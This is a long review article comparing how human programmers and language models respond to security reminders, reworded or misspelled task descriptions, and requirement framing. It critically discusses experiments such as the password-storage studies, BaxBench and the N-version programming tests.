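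The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of four groups. The first group received only the task. The second also received the sentence "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." The third received "Please use an AI Tool of your choice" instead, and the fourth received both sentences. Everyone could use the internet, including AI tools. This design is cleaner than the earlier ones because the groups' instructions differed only in these sentences, and people had already agreed to take part.

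The table shows the scores for first and final submissions. Between the two, anyone whose program stored passwords unprotected received a request to secure them. The scores leave out two programs that didn't work, one from the task-only group and one from the AI-only group.

| Added instruction | First submission, mean | First submission, median | First submissions scoring at least 6 | Final submission, mean |
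|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0 | 4 of 20 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 3.4 |
| Store securely | 4.0 | 5.8 | 10 of 20 | 4.6 |
| Store securely and use AI | 3.3 | 3.5 | 9 of 20 | 3.9 |

Yardim and colleagues compared the first submissions with rank tests, which use the order of the scores instead of their exact values, and corrected the p-values for six comparisons. The security sentence significantly raised scores over the task alone (p = 0.006) and over the AI sentence alone (p < 0.001). The two sentences together also raised scores significantly over the AI sentence alone (p = 0.002), but their improvement over the task alone was only just significant (p = 0.048).

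They also report the size of each difference as a rank-biserial correlation, which was 0.53 for the security sentence against the task alone. This measure pairs each of the 20 developers who had the security sentence with each of the 19 in the task-only group who had a working program. The developer with the sentence scored higher in 63% of these pairs and lower in 11%, and the rest were ties. The correlation is the difference between the two percentages.

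Half of the developers who received the sentence alone still scored below 6 at first, and four of them stored the passwords without hashing them. Some developers in the study believed that Base64 was secure, and others confused hashing with encryption.

Most developers who weren't told to store passwords securely could still do it when asked. After the follow-up request, the number of people in the task-only group who scored at least 6 rose from 4 to 13, and the group's final average of 5.2 was the highest of any group. Almost everyone in this group got a second chance that focused on the passwords, while few in the security groups did, so the result doesn't mean that asking late works better than asking early.

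Developers were also poor judges of what they would have done without the security sentence. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway. In the two groups that didn't receive it, only six of 38 working programs hashed the passwords at first.

### What AI assistance changed

Of the 80 developers, 46 said they had used an AI assistant, most often ChatGPT. Using one made little difference unless the instructions also mentioned security. In the two groups without the security sentence, 3 of 20 AI users with working programs hashed the passwords at first, compared with 3 of 18 developers who didn't use AI.

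Yardim and colleagues found that, in the group that received both sentences, all 13 AI users hashed the passwords, but only one of the seven who did not use AI did. The AI users' scores were also significantly higher (p = 0.014). Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI assistants can strengthen the effect of a security instruction.

That conclusion is plausible, but the groups being compared weren't formed at random. The seven developers who didn't use AI had ignored one of their two instructions, so they may also have paid less attention to the other. At least three of them thought their passwords were already secure, so some had misunderstood what security required. In the group given only the security sentence, developers could choose whether to use AI, and 9 of the 11 who used it hashed the passwords, as did 7 of the 9 who didn't. This small difference gives little support to the idea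 that AI itself improved the results.

Yardim and colleagues also suggest that AI contributed to the rise in scores since 2019. The average first score rose by 0.4 points without the security sentence and by 1.8 points with it. But something other than AI must explain much of the rise, because even the nine developers who had the security sentence and didn't use AI averaged 3.7, compared with 2.2 for freelancers with the request in 2019. The later study also used a different hiring platform.

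The same paper includes a smaller laboratory study in which the researchers recorded the screens of 21 students. One student, whose instructions did not include the security sentence, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and the answer also recommended bcrypt. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt.

The recordings also show how a developer's own request to an assistant affects the result. Of two students who wanted to avoid installing an extra library, one asked ChatGPT how to hash a password "using a random salt" and received code with a salt. The other asked only how to hash a password and received code without one. Two more students asked for secure storage in similar words, but ChatGPT suggested bcrypt to one and PBKDF2, another slow hashing method, to the other. Yardim and colleagues attribute this to differences in the context the students provided. Random variation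 in ChatGPT's output could also explain it, since nobody reran the prompts.

### Is this an effect of wording?

The security sentence adds a requirement rather than rewording the request. A program that stores passwords as plain text can satisfy a request for working registration, but not one that also asks for secure storage. The experiments therefore show that developers depend on what a client states, but not that they write different code when the same requirements are worded differently.

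Many of the freelancers in the 2019 study did not assume, as a security expert might, that any request to store passwords implies storing them securely. One replied to the follow-up request with "I cannot find it in requirements", and others told Naiakshina and colleagues that a client who wants security should ask for it. A developer who thinks this way learns something new from a sentence asking for secure storage, rather than being reminded of a known duty, much as a coding agent with a bug to fix learns from a statement of the desired behavior.

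Even if the expert is right, the experiments don't measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because none of them compared two wordings of the security request, such as "ensure that the user password is stored securely" and "make sure you store users' passwords safely". If developers given those two sentences wrote programs with clearly different scores, that would be evidence of fragility.

The result also depends on how developers interpret "securely". In 2019, seven of the 21 freelancers who were asked from the start to store passwords securely ended up using Base64 or reversible encryption. Naming a suitable method, such as bcrypt, might have prevented these mistakes, but it would also have given developers more information.

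### A similar reminder for language models

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, tested how a security reminder affects the code that language models write. They asked 11 models to write the server side of 28 web applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, 392 tasks in all. They checked whether each program worked and then attacked it. For applications that store passwords, the attacks included searching the database for unprotected passwords and trying to recover hashed ones with lists of likely guesses.

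In one version of the experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." The three models trained to reason at length (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) then produced considerably more programs that worked and resisted every attack. The other models in the comparison did not improve significantly.

Two of the applications closely resemble the developers' task. One lets users create an account and log in, and the other has a login page. The table shows how often the working programs had poorly protected credentials, a category that includes badly stored passwords. The last column shows the results for a longer instruction that also listed the weaknesses to avoid in each application.

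| Application | No reminder | General reminder | Weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account creation | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| Login page | 11% | 6% | 6% |

The reminder lowered these failure rates by only 5 or 6 percentage points. In the 2026 experiment with developers, 84% of working programs had no hashing in the group without the security sentence, compared with 25% in the group with it, a difference of 59 points.

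The gap between these numbers exists partly because the models protected the credentials in more than 80% of their working programs without a reminder, which left them much less room to improve. Comparing the odds of failure, the ratio of failures to successes, partly corrects for this. By this measure, the reminder still had a larger effect on the developers, cutting their odds by a factor of about 16, compared with about 1.7 for the models on account creation and 1.9 on the login page.

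These results still do not show that people respond more strongly than models to a security reminder. The reminder given to developers named passwords, while the one given to models mentioned only security in general. The developers extended an existing Java project, while the models wrote complete applications in many frameworks. The definitions of failure also differ. An unsalted hash counts as protection in the figure for developers but might not survive an attack in BaxBench.

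The models' averages also combine very different results. Vero and colleagues generated ten programs per task from most models but only one from each reasoning model, so the table mainly reflects the models that benefited least from the reminder overall. In an application for storing users' secrets, the share of working programs with poorly protected credentials was 100% without the reminder and 98% with it. The models' better record on ordinary passwords may therefore reflect the many examples of login code in their training data rather than a general tendency to protect sensitive information.

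Newer models can respond more strongly to a reminder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) added one sentence about security to 450 tasks. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most programs were still insecure with the reminder. It did little to make the models restrict which data users could see or which outside addresses a server could contact.

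When Vero and colleagues gave more detailed instructions, listing the weaknesses to avoid, more programs were secure but fewer worked. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a small test on BaxBench tasks. With detailed security requirements, 86% of the working programs withstood every attack, compared with 65% without a reminder. But fewer programs worked, so the number that both worked and were secure was almost the same, at 18 of 28 with the requirements and 17 without a reminder.

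A security instruction can also change parts of a program that have little to do with the original task. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) tested this on 400 web applications that coding agents wrote. A block of security instructions roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the applications declared, and it often led agents to add login systems to applications that had no users.

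Like the student who ignored the advice about bcrypt, models sometimes write insecure code even when they can identify the weakness. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) placed agents in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. The agents could identify the relevant weakness in at least 64% of cases, yet they still copied it into new code, often because they followed the project's style. A general security reminder increased the share of secure programs but didn't remove the influence of the surrounding insecure code.

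## Human designers and teams given the same needs

Even freelancers who received the same instructions in the password experiments differed widely in how securely they stored the passwords. Such differences are the human counterpart of sampling noise in a model.

### One specification, four companies

Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009), in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, measured differences between professional teams. Their research laboratory in Norway sent 81 software companies a specification for a web-based system it needed to keep track of its studies, and 35 replied with a fixed price. The standard deviation of the prices was about two thirds of the average. It was closer to a fifth for Norwegian road projects of similar cost.

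The laboratory then paid four of the companies to build the system separately. Each team had two developers and a project manager. The teams had similar experience, and all used Java. All four systems went into use, and the researchers compared them.

| Company | Days to deliver | Usability score | Reliability | Ease of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 81 | 113 | Good | Good |
| B | Over 81 | 86 | Good | Poor |
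| C | 79 | 84 | Poor | Poor |
| D | 65 | 117 | Fair | Good |

The researchers measured reliability by counting the defects found once the systems were in use, doubling the weight with each level of severity. The weighted totals ranged from 10 to 31. Company D charged 6.4 times as much as company C, the cheapest, but a higher price didn't guarantee a better system. Company B also had ample resources, but two outside experts thought its code would be hard to maintain.

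Usability varied least, with a standard deviation of 17% of the average, compared with almost 50% for defects. Anda and colleagues point out that the specification described usability more clearly than reliability or maintenance. For instance, it called for an interface like that of the laboratory's existing web system. This clearer description may have made the four designs more similar, though four companies are too few to be sure.

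These figures overstate the role of chance. The researchers chose companies with very different prices, and the teams also organized their work differently. Company D's developers worked full time in one room, while company B's worked part time from different offices. The comparison is therefore more like sending one request to four different models than rerunning a single model.

The prices also depended on what a company had seen before. About half of the bidders had already quoted for a vaguer description of the same system, and on average they asked for much more than the companies that saw only the final specification. Both groups were pricing the same final text, so a specification's effect on people may depend partly on earlier versions they have seen.

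### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

If programmers' mistakes were independent, a customer could reduce errors by buying three programs and using the majority answer. If each program failed on one input in 1,000, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a million. Engineers call this N-version programming, and some have used it in aircraft and railway signals.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. An earlier experiment had used the same specification and exposed ambiguities, which the researchers then fixed. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers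 ran it on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that made no errors. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had made mistakes independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistake. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers.

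Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared mistakes came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. People can make the same mistake on a clearly worded task because part of it is hard. So when everyone in an experiment gets the same wording, a common error isn't enough to show that the wording caused it.

The four Norwegian systems had only one reported defect in common, which seems to contradict this result. But those researchers counted the few problems people noticed in ordinary use. A million tests with known answers would probably have revealed more shared mistakes.

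The students' programs also varied in length, from 327 to 1,004 lines, and students spent from four to 70 hours debugging and testing them. As with code from language models, programs written very differently could give the same answers.

Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and people have begun to generate many from a single specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions from the same model may share even more mistakes than versions written by different people, because they all come from the same training.

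### The same list, called "ideas" or "requirements"

Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014) asked 42 people to design a health and fitness app from a list of features. One group received the features as "requirements", such as "The system shall measure calorie intake." The other group received the same features in the same order, but labelled "ideas" and worded with "might" instead of "shall". The group given requirements produced designs that were significantly less original (p = 0.004).

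*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) describes two experiments, with 42 and 34 people. The first is the 2014 experiment, reported again with new scores for how practical the designs were, so the evidence comes from 76 people in total. The 2021 journal version doesn't add a third experiment.

The first experiment took place at Lancaster University in Britain, with postgraduate students of management and engineering who all had at least a year's experience of software development. They had an hour to sketch screens for the app on paper. Two judges then scored the shuffled, anonymous designs from 1 to 5 for originality, meaning how unlike existing apps they were, and for practicality, meaning how straightforward and suited to real use they were.

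The second experiment, with students at the University of Oulu in Finland, used five priority levels for the requirements. The table shows the average scores.

| University | Wording | People | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | Ideas | 21 | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Lancaster | Requirements | 21 | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Oulu | Ideas | 17 | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Oulu | Prioritized requirements | 17 | 2.06 | 3.12 |

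Requirements made the designs less original but more practical in both experiments, and all four differences were statistically significant. At Lancaster, 12 of the 21 designs based on ideas scored 4 or 5 for originality, compared with one of the 21 based on requirements. Across all possible pairs of one design from each group, the design based on ideas was more original in 66% of pairs and less original in 16%.

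The size of the effect is uncertain. The difference between those two percentages is about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.74. Each group also worked in its own room, so anything that happened in one room could have affected a whole group. One of the researchers was a judge in the first experiment, but this is less of a concern because judges from outside the research team found the same pattern in the second.

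Priorities don't seem to explain much. Designs based on the prioritized requirements scored lower for practicality than those based on the plain requirements (3.12 against 3.48), but the Oulu students who received ideas also scored lower than their Lancaster counterparts. Differences between the students or the judges could account for that. The researchers acknowledge that isolating the effect of priorities would require giving all three lists to people from the same group.

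### Do "might" and "shall" mean the same thing?

Mohanani and colleagues conclude that designers are "highly susceptible to minor changes" in how others describe what they want. They treat the result as a framing effect, in which people respond differently to formally identical problems.

The two lists do differ, though. In a specification, "shall" means that the system must do something, while "might" leaves the choice open. A designer who reads that the system might measure calories can reasonably leave calories out and use the space for something new. The change from "might" to "shall" sets how much authority the text has, as did the sentence that told coding agents whether to follow the code or the documentation.

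The designers seem to have noticed the difference. When asked afterward how important the list had been in guiding their designs, the Lancaster students rated requirements 4.10 out of 5 on average and ideas 3.14. At Oulu, the averages were 3.94 and 2.29.

The source of the list may also have contributed to the result. The researchers compiled its 25 features from existing health and fitness apps, and the judges counted a design as original if it differed from such apps. Designers who followed the list closely would therefore tend to score low on originality and perhaps high on practicality. The judges didn't score how many of the listed features each design included, so it isn't clear whether the group with requirements had fewer new ideas or just spent more of the hour on the listed features.

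The researchers attribute the result to "requirements fixation", a tendency to rely too heavily on anything labeled a requirement. If fixation fully explained the result, designers who thought the list more important should have produced less original work. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between a more structured list and originality was −0.43, and it barely changed, to −0.40, after controlling for the importance ratings. The corresponding correlation for practicality fell more, from 0.34 to 0.20. A single question about importance is a crude measure of fixation, so a better measure might give a different answer.

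*How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*, a follow-up study, examined the process more directly by analyzing transcripts of conversations between 42 software designers working in 21 pairs. The designers tended to accept the requirements and priorities they received and to reject newer ideas. This fits the fixation account, but professionals might also respond this way to a client's firm instructions.

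A fairer test of rewording, which neither experiment included, would compare two lists that differ only in phrasing, such as "The system shall measure calorie intake" in one and "The system must measure calorie intake" in the other. If those lists led to designs as different as the ones in these experiments, people would be sensitive to phrasing alone.

Despite this objection, Mohanani and colleagues' practical advice still holds. They suggest using the word "requirement" only for needs that are important and well supported by evidence. Clients often use it for a passing preference, which designers then treat as fixed. Reserving the word would give designers more accurate information, whatever the psychological mechanism.

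### Passive sentences and unclear pronouns

Guides to writing specifications often warn against the passive voice because it can hide who does what. Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò (2014), in *On The Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modelling*, tested this advice with students in Munich. Each student read seven requirements from real projects, either all passive or all active. One passive requirement was "All transaction details shall be obtained from the Statement Database." The active version began "The system shall obtain all transaction details".

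Each student then drew a domain model, a diagram of the people and things that a system deals with and the connections between them. The researchers compared each diagram with a model answer and counted what was missing. They excluded four of the 19 students for failing a knowledge test, misunderstanding the task or not finishing.

| Average number missed | Active (7 students) | Passive (8 students) | p-value |
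|---|---|---|---|
| People and systems that act | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Things they act on | 1.29 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Connections | 4.14 | 7.88 | 0.02 |

Students given passive sentences missed almost twice as many connections as those given active sentences. They had little trouble identifying who was acting, although that is the problem the guides warn about.

The result for connections is fragile. The researchers ran three tests and, in each, tested only for harm from the passive voice. Correcting for three comparisons raises the p-value from 0.02 to 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual level. Three students given passive sentences couldn't draw connections at all, even though they had identified the people and things quite well. In such a small group, these three could account for much of the difference.

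Some of the active sentences also contained more information than their passive versions. For example, a passive requirement about a car's indicator lights included the phrase "which turn signal is set" but did not specify who sets it, while the active version named the driver. Students with the passive version did much worse at identifying the driver as the person acting, but their text never mentioned a driver.

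*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) reanalyzed the same data with Bayesian statistics, which estimate how likely different sizes of effect are instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. It found that the effects of the passive voice were much weaker than the original analysis suggested. The reanalysis added no new data, so it is still limited by the small number of students.

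A later experiment collected new data by having 25 people from industry and universities draw domain models from four requirements with different faults. The passive voice had only a minor effect, but unclear pronouns had a strong one, particularly in leading people to draw incorrect connections.

In the requirement "When the scanner sends a file to the server, it shall record the time," the word "it" could mean the scanner or the server. Two readers could interpret it differently, and neither would have any sign of a mistake. Replacing "it" with "the server" would remove the ambiguity. Like a deleted condition in a programming task, the unclear pronoun leaves out information that the reader needs.

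When a passive sentence omits the actor, there is often only one plausible candidate. If transaction details "shall be obtained" from a database, the system almost certainly obtains them. In a separate study of requirements documents, domain experts judged the passive voice mostly unproblematic because the surrounding text often supplied what was missing. People therefore seem to cope with a change of sentence form when the context leaves a single sensible reading, but go wrong when it leaves two. The coding agents in RealSWE showed a similar pattern.

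### From diagrams to working code

Neither the app designs nor the domain models were programs. A wrong connection in a diagram might lead to a wrong program, but the developer might notice it while writing the code, or a client could correct it. In the Norwegian project, the laboratory's staff spent between 85 and 155 hours on each company, partly to clarify requirements and test the results. Students working alone with seven sentences had no such help, so unclear wording may do less harm in practice than it did in the experiments. It could also do more, because a real specification has many more sentences to misread.

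Most of the participants were also students. This matters less in a study of how people read pronouns than in one of how they design apps, because experienced designers tend to be more skeptical of the requirements they receive. Mohanani and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts.

Small samples are harder to excuse, because they left the experiments unlikely to detect small effects. In the missile experiment, six of the 27 students (22%) wrote a program that passed every test. Researchers giving a similar task to two groups would need about 220 programmers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a wording that lowered this share to 12%. They would need more than 26,000 in each group to detect a fall of one percentage point, which is about the average loss that realistic edits caused for models in *NLPerturbator*.

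No experiment on people has come close to that size. People appear steady under harmless rewording, but an effect as small as the one in models could have gone undetected. An experiment would need considerably fewer programmers if each did several tasks, some in each wording, because each person's results could then be compared across wordings.

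## People and models given the same reworded instructions

The experiments on developers and designers used different tasks and scores from those on models, so a gap between people and models could come from differences between the experiments. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) avoided this problem in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* by making the same changes to the instructions for both. The tasks were text classification rather than programming, with participants choosing a label for a short text. Typing errors and reversing the order of the answers affected people less than models, while new answer labels affected both.

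### Ten people or 100 answers for each text

In four tasks, the models rated how offensive a text was, rated how polite it was, judged whether a reply was ironic, and named the emotion in a text. People did only the offensiveness task, which had five labels, and the emotion task, which had 13. These questions often have no single right answer. "The dog ran towards me", for example, could express joy or fear. Li and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of answers instead of counting correct ones.

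Five open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, each gave 100 answers for each combination of text and wording. In a smaller sample, ten people answered for each combination. The participants were native English speakers from the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person labeled 20 texts and saw only one wording of a task.

For each task, Li and colleagues showed people either a base instruction or one of nine changed versions. They expected changes such as typing errors, synonyms, capital letters and a new order of labels to have no effect on people. They expected other changes to matter, such as new labels, added definitions or a request for a confidence score.

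The researchers measured each shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of answers that a label receives under two instructions, and M is the average of P and Q, then

divergence = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where Σ means adding up over all the labels. The result is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

### Were people steadier?

Divergence from the base instruction averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models.

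The higher average for people doesn't mean that the changes affected them more, because two groups of ten people will usually give somewhat different answers even to the same instruction. With five equally popular labels and natural logarithms, chance alone produces a divergence of roughly 0.1 between two sets of ten answers, but only about 0.01 between two sets of 100. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the small human sample may have raised the figure for people. They could have measured this effect by giving the base instruction to a second group of ten.

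The standard deviations are better evidence that people were steadier. Every change moved people's answers by a similar amount, as noise would, while some changes moved the models' answers far more than others. But the choice of changes exaggerates the difference. For each task, Li and colleagues chose six of the nine changes for their large, medium or small effects on the models, which guaranteed a wide spread for the models but not for people. The models' figure also combines five different models, and the largest was the least sensitive.

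### Which changes shifted people's answers

In a separate statistical test, 8 of the 18 changes significantly shifted people's answers. The table shows the results for most of the changes.

| Change | Task | Significant shift in people? |
|---|---|---|
| A seven-point scale instead of five labels | Offensiveness | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| New names for emotions, such as "terror" for "fear" | Emotion | Yes (p < 0.001) |
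| New names for levels, such as "mild" | Offensiveness | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Definitions of the task and labels | Offensiveness | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Most labels misspelled, such as "feer" and "angr" | Emotion | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| "Offensiv" for "offensive" in every label | Offensiveness | No |
| Labels in a shuffled order | Emotion | No |
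| Labels in capitals | Both | No |
| "And" for "or" before the last label | Both | No |

Typing errors and reversed labels affected people too, though less than they affected the models. Some of the eight results may be false alarms, since 18 tests would produce about one by chance. The test also treats all answers as independent, although each person gave 20 of them, so one unusually strict rater could shift the ratings of 20 texts and make a difference look more certain than it is.

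The two clearest shifts came from changes that were more than rewordings. Terror is stronger than fear, and someone who would choose the top rating has to answer 7 on a seven-point scale instead of 5 on a five-level scale. People and models both responding to such changes isn't evidence that both are too sensitive to wording.

People saw typing errors only in the labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they cope with errors in the task description, which is where the errors were in most of the programming experiments.

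### The cost of reading misspelled words

Research on reading offers one reason people might cope well with such errors. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had letters in the wrong order.

| Letters out of order | Example | Words read per minute |
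|---|---|---|
| None | "could not solve the problem" | 255 |
| Inside the word | "cuold not slove the probelm" | 227 |
| At the end | "coudl not sloev the problme" | 189 |
| At the beginning | "oculd not oslve the rpoblem" | 163 |

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, though half reported not understanding a few words. The errors mainly slowed their reading, by 11 to 36%, and the students looked back more often when the beginnings of words were wrong.

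Wrong letters are harder to read than misplaced ones. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing letters at least doubled reading time, and quadrupled it when the replacements looked different from the originals and came at the start of the word, as in "fyoblem" for "problem". Comprehension also suffered in most cases. Many of the typing errors in the code experiments replaced letters, so results from jumbled words may overstate people's tolerance of those errors.

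A standard language model can't slow down for a damaged word the way a person can, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. A reasoning model can write more text before it answers, which may give it a chance to work out what the word means. An experiment that measured only the pass rate would miss the extra time people spend reading.

### Working out what the writer meant

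Readers also use their expectations to correct errors. According to the noisy-channel theory, they treat a sentence as a possibly damaged copy of what the writer intended and weigh two probabilities:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(seen | intended) × P(intended)

The first term on the right is the probability that the writer would make this mistake, and the second is the probability that the writer would want to express this meaning at all. Suppose a request asks for "the lest number in a list". The writer may have dropped a letter from "least" or typed the wrong vowel in "last". If both requests are equally common but dropped letters are three times as common as that wrong vowel, the probability that the writer meant "least" is 75%, though a careful developer might still ask which word was meant.

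Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, tested the theory by asking people to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer might have meant "gifts" or "is". People's corrections depended on which meaning was more plausible and on how often writers make each kind of mistake. The error rates estimated from these corrections closely matched those found in experiments on sentence production.

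People don't reliably make this kind of correction, though. MIT News' *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life* describes experiments with sentences such as "The man gave the ice cream the child." When adding or deleting one word would make a sentence sensible, people took it literally about half the time. When it needed two such edits, they took it literally about 97% of the time. People were also more willing to assume that a word was missing than that one had been added.

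Researchers disagree about why people arrive at nonliteral readings. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some think readers misinterpret the sentence itself, while others think readers understand it correctly but make a mistake later, when answering a question about it.

A reader has little reason to correct a sentence that makes sense, and a request for the largest even number still makes sense without the word "even". The theory therefore predicts that people will cope well with the misspelling "evne" but miss the deleted word, unless an example or another part of the specification reveals it.

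### What carries over to programming

Li and colleagues' comparison of people and models on classification tasks gives some reason to expect developers to handle surface errors better than models. However, the study changed only the instruction, not the text to be labeled, so participants who had learned the task could stop reading the instruction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have done this, which would make people look less sensitive to the changes. A developer can't ignore the specification in the same way, because it describes the program to write.

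Webson, Loo and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, found that people reliably ignored irrelevant instructions and, like models, still performed well on the underlying task. Consistent answers across rewordings can therefore come from ignoring the instruction as well as from understanding it.

A model that writes code can also copy errors from the request into its program, which can't happen when it only chooses a label. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that word-level edits to HumanEval made scores collapse almost completely for this reason. One program had the right logic but couldn't run because it contained "numbe r" and "i nt". In *NLPerturbator*, which edited only the English description, adding spaces inside words lowered the average HumanEval score by less than two points. The larger drop in *Brittlebench* may be due to damage to the code in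 the request. A programmer would probably recognize "i nt" as the Python function int, but neither experiment tested people.

Li and colleagues recommend that future work use more objective tasks. Programming would be a good candidate, because hidden tests can score every program.

### Which words programmers and models rely on

An older study, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared the attention programmers and models pay to task descriptions. Two experienced programmers marked the important words in 1,138 HumanEval and MBPP tasks. On average, they marked seven of the roughly 30 words in a description. Most of the marked words described properties ("largest"), operations ("sort") or conditions ("if" and what follows).

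The researchers then estimated which words influenced six models, including GPT-4. In one method, they replaced each word with another model's guess, generated the program again and measured how much the program's text changed. The programmers had marked about 52% of the five most influential words for CodeGen-2.7B and 33% for GPT-4. Choosing words at random would give roughly 24%.

Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may reason differently from programmers. The evidence is weak because the result depended on the method. When they deleted words instead of replacing them, GPT-4 agreed with the programmers slightly more than the other models did. Sampling noise could also have lowered GPT-4's score with the replacement method, which counts any change in the program's text, including a new variable name.

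Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs and attributed 27% of the errors to how the model had used the description. In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's program required at least one "b". None of the words in "followed by zero or more" were among those that most influenced the model. The researchers attributed 31% of CodeGen's sampled errors to its use of the description, but only 8% of GPT-4's (3 of 39).

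The programmers marked the words they considered important, which may differ from the words that would change their code. To find the latter, researchers would need to give programmers edited descriptions too. The models are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### The same altered code for students and models

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, came closer to a direct comparison in programming, but altered the code instead of the request. They used results from 50 computer science students who had read short functions and predicted their output, and gave the same functions to seven small models. Some functions had meaningless or misleading names, and others had a scrambled structure, but every version of a function behaved the same. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the students and the two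 best models.

| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Scrambled structure | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Scrambled structure, meaningless names | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Misleading names lowered the models' scores by 11 or 12 points and the students' by 2.4, but the students' figure is too uncertain to show that people rely less on surface clues. The students' percentages are consistent with a total of 600 answers, or about 120 per version, which gives the 2.4-point loss a margin of error of roughly 12 points in either direction. Their true loss could be as large as the models'.

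Le and colleagues also highlight the most experienced students, whose score rose from 40% to 56% with misleading names. Those percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Code that confuses people may also be hard for models to predict. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's predictions with recordings of programmers' brain activity. Code that the model predicted poorly tended to produce a stronger brain response associated with confusion. This doesn't show that rewording a request would change the programs that people or models write.

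### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that gave developers and models the same reworded programming tasks. The closest human evidence comes from teaching studies that gave students the same exercise with and without a story around it. Several found that the story had little effect on students' success, although another suggested that it might help. Because a story also adds details, these studies don't test phrasing alone.

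A direct experiment could use new tasks that people and models each solve about 60% of the time, so that scores have room to rise or fall. Each task would need three versions: the original, a rewording and one with a necessary condition removed. Two people who hadn't seen the solution would check that the rewording kept the meaning. The third version would show whether the experiment could detect a change that should affect the code.

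Each developer would do six different tasks without AI assistance, two in each version. The models would receive the same texts, and the same hidden tests would score every program. Both groups would need the same opportunity to ask questions. To measure noise, the researchers would compare programs that different developers wrote from the same wording with one another, and do the same for programs from repeated runs of each model.

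The main result would be the difference between two losses:

extra loss for models = (original − reworded pass rate for models) − (original − reworded pass rate for developers)

With 300 developers, the study would have 600 human-written programs for each version. If the programs were independent, that would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the developers' pass rate from 60% to about 52%. A one-point fall would probably go undetected. The researchers should also record how long each developer takes, because people might solve a misspelled task just as often but take longer.
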